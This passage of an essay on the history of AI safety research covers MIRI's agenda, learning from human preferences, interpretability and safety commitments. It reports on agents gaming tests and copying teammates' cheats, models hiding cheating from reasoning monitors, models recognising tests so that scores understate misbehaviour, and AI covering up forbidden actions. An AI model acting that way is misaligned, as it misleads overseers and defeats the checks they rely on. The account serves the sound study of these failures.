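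When MIRI posted the agenda on the online forum LessWrong, a reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and thought safety and capability had to develop together. MIRI moved some way in this direction in 2016, when its *New paper* announced a second agenda, on systems that learn, which would take about half of MIRI's research time. *2017 Updates and Strategy* reports that MIRI's senior staff then decided that general AI would probably arrive sooner than they had thought.

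In 2017 MIRI started a programme to find a basis for AI other than gradient descent, the gradual adjustment by which neural networks learn. Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that this project had "largely failed". He did not mean the theory of ideal agents, which MIRI continued to support. Soares did not know whether the team, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory was to blame, but thought progress had been too slow for a field working to a deadline.

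MIRI stopped supporting the older theory for a similar reason. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, and in 2023 MIRI began putting policy and communications ahead of research. In a poll of its researchers that autumn, the median forecast was that general AI was nine years away. In June 2024 MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team. It praised the team's work but said that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, had become pessimistic about significant results arriving in time.

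Companies make little visible use of the theory when they train or test language models. It may still prove useful, and one commenter on MIRI's announcement wanted it ready for a period when AI can help with the research. The agenda's informal warnings have held up much better than its mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein expected capable systems to find unintended shortcuts and to have reasons to deceive their operators. They also warned that a system that behaved well in tests might not behave well afterwards.

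### Learning from human preferences

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked on a safety problem using systems that could already learn. They wanted to train an agent to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily define. A person watched pairs of short video clips of the agent and chose the better one in each pair. A second program, called a reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that predicted these choices, using the formula

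probability that the person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scored one point more than B, the model predicted that the person would choose A 73 per cent of the time, and a two-point lead raised this to 88 per cent. The agent then trained to earn high scores. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) developed the approach into a research plan for building agents that do what their users intend rather than, for example, exploit a bug in a simulator.

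These researchers worked mainly with simulated robots and video games, but the method also suited language models because it requires only that a person can compare two outputs. It is now a standard part of training these models. It has been used far more widely than the other three kinds of early work considered here.

Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning from human feedback made AI safer. In tests that OpenAI reported in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained with this method to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times larger. This was progress on safety, because the model did more of what people wanted, but it also made a small model much more useful. Critics argue that the method helped turn language models into popular products, which attracted money and left less time for harder safety problems. Defenders reply that companies would soon have found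 another way to make models follow instructions, and that safety researchers needed working systems to study.

Both effects are probably real, but the commercial one is easier to see. A known fault of the method is that it rewards whatever evaluators like. Vaid (2026) notes in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that models trained to please evaluators tend to agree with their users' views. But OpenAI also used human preferences to train ChatGPT, and MIRI credits its release with making policymakers and the public more willing to discuss the risk of extinction, an effect nobody could have planned on in 2017.

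### Systems that game their objectives

Soares and Fallenstein illustrated their warning about shortcuts with a 2002 experiment in which a search program was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, it produced a circuit that used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, listed such failures among practical research problems. In one of its examples, a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess switches off its camera.

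Today's coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, sometimes rewrite the tests meant to check their work, or write code that just outputs the answer a test expects. Researchers call this reward hacking. The forecast of this behavior has lasted because it assumed only a learner that is good at raising its score and a score that is an imperfect measure of what people want.

In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid studied how this behaviour spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In some experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions.

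| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team with an empty record, after reading that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Record showed only honest work | 4% |
| Record showed a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An AI reviewer had checked the cheats and rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

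The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little, but the effect of seeing an accepted cheat is very large. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat then cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, but also that a cheat shows them a working method, which they can copy even after a reviewer has rejected it. A team that wants to stop the spread may therefore have to remove rejected cheats from the shared record.

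Some results were more encouraging. Where one cheater had led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, a single warning from an honest agent cut the number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, as the higher rate fell to 39 per cent. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid is cautious about this result because another study found that a different Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

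Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a cheat by itself. The agents were trying to prove theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. One agent discovered it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The platform shared every accepted proof automatically, other agents copied the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

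It is less certain how strongly such behaviour spreads outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that exchanged exploits on a message board. They probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have influenced them less than it seems.

The early descriptions gave researchers a name for the problem and signs to look for, but not a way to fix it. Vaid cites an experiment in which developers used a monitor to penalise models whose written reasoning revealed cheating. Under strong training pressure, the models continued to cheat but stopped revealing it there.

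### Understanding models from the inside

At each stage of its calculation, a neural network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. For years, many hoped to break a network down completely into understandable parts so that they could check directly whether it was deceiving anyone.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why a team at Google DeepMind gave up this aim. The team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which describe an activation as a combination of a few simpler features. For the first half of the year, it tried to improve the method's scores and learned little about whether the method was useful. When the team then tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, they were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but much simpler methods were better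 at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar decision a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team would concentrate on research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining how a model works had proved difficult, and other needs had become urgent. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they do write. Investigators also needed to find out why Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

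One of the new tools, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), turns activations into ordinary language. It is built from two copies of a model. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activation. Training does not directly require the description to be true, and the researchers checked important findings by other methods. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

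Some researchers still think full understanding is possible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which suggested that networks pack unrelated ideas together. In the model's last layer, almost no neurons made sense on their own. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He calls his view a working hypothesis. If he is right, the two teams may have turned away from full understanding just as it was becoming achievable.

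Anthropic's decision still looks sensible because AI is changing so fast that even research succeeding within 18 months will have to work on much more capable models.

### Tests that models recognise

Safety tests can lose their value as models improve. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, it found none. Nanda explains that the model was much better than earlier ones at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested with those on a prompt saying it was talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference while the model ran. This seemed to stop the model from treating the situation as a test, so the researchers could use their tests again.

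Later models were harder to check by reading their output. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

A simple formula shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of cases when it thinks the situation is real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share q of tests. The test will then measure

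m × (1 − q)

If m is 10 per cent and q is zero, the test gives the correct rate, 10 per cent. If the next model behaves no better but recognises nine tests in ten, the score falls to 1 per cent. Developers who looked only at the score would think they had made the model ten times safer.

Subtracting activations is useful, but it may change more than the model's belief about being tested, so the result might not match the model's ordinary behaviour. It also works only if researchers can find that belief in the activations. Tests of this sort therefore need regular replacement, whereas a gas mask filter could still stop phosgene after a year in storage.

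### Commitments tied to thresholds

MIRI reported that 16 AI companies also committed, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publishing safety frameworks with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it. This is a sensible way to prepare for an uncertain date, because the safety measures depend on what a model can do rather than on a forecast. But a company can change its own framework, and it may be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, as with Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

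Some related promises have had clearer outcomes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method for finding ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards. It then removed the goal from the roadmap. This was a development target rather than a capability threshold, and Anthropic judged its own success, but the goal was specific enough that people could have noticed if Anthropic missed it.

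OpenAI dropped a much larger commitment. In 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to solve the alignment problem in four years. It disbanded the team the next year, after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Like Britain's rest centres in 1939, the team depended on resources that the people running it did not control.

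### Where the historical rules fit

Early work on reward hacking, like radar, relied on the most reliable part of a forecast and stayed useful when other parts turned out to be wrong. MIRI's mathematics was also meant to apply to almost any advanced AI, but it depended on having enough time. Watson-Watt could put an imperfect radar set into service, whereas an unfinished theory of ideal agents gave developers little they could use. Asking whether the 2014 agenda would still be useful if advanced AI arrived in half the expected time would have been a good test of it. Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be, but MIRI's later decisions suggest otherwise.

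General capacity has held up better in the form of people's skills. Evan Hubinger was doing alignment research at MIRI in 2020, and in 2026 he co-authored Anthropic's tool for putting activations into words. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for Redwood Research and other safety groups. It is hard to know how many of these people would have entered the field without MIRI, but their skills did not depend on its original forecast.

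Trials have been as valuable as the history would suggest. Nanda's team now aims to check after about two weeks whether a line of research has produced anything useful on a measurable task. It could not have done much of this work years earlier, because models have only recently begun to recognise tests. This supports Ord's argument that some research is better done later. Claude Sonnet 4.5's precise score of zero could mislead, much as the figure of 50 casualties a ton did, but this time Anthropic's researchers investigated how the number had arisen before relying on it.

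The rule about exaggerated threats is the hardest to apply. Preference training may have added to the danger by making AI more profitable, but this happened because customers liked the product, not because a rival felt threatened. It is also too early to say whether the threat is exaggerated. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Good behaviour by today's models is some evidence against that worry, but it is weaker if the models can tell when someone is testing them.
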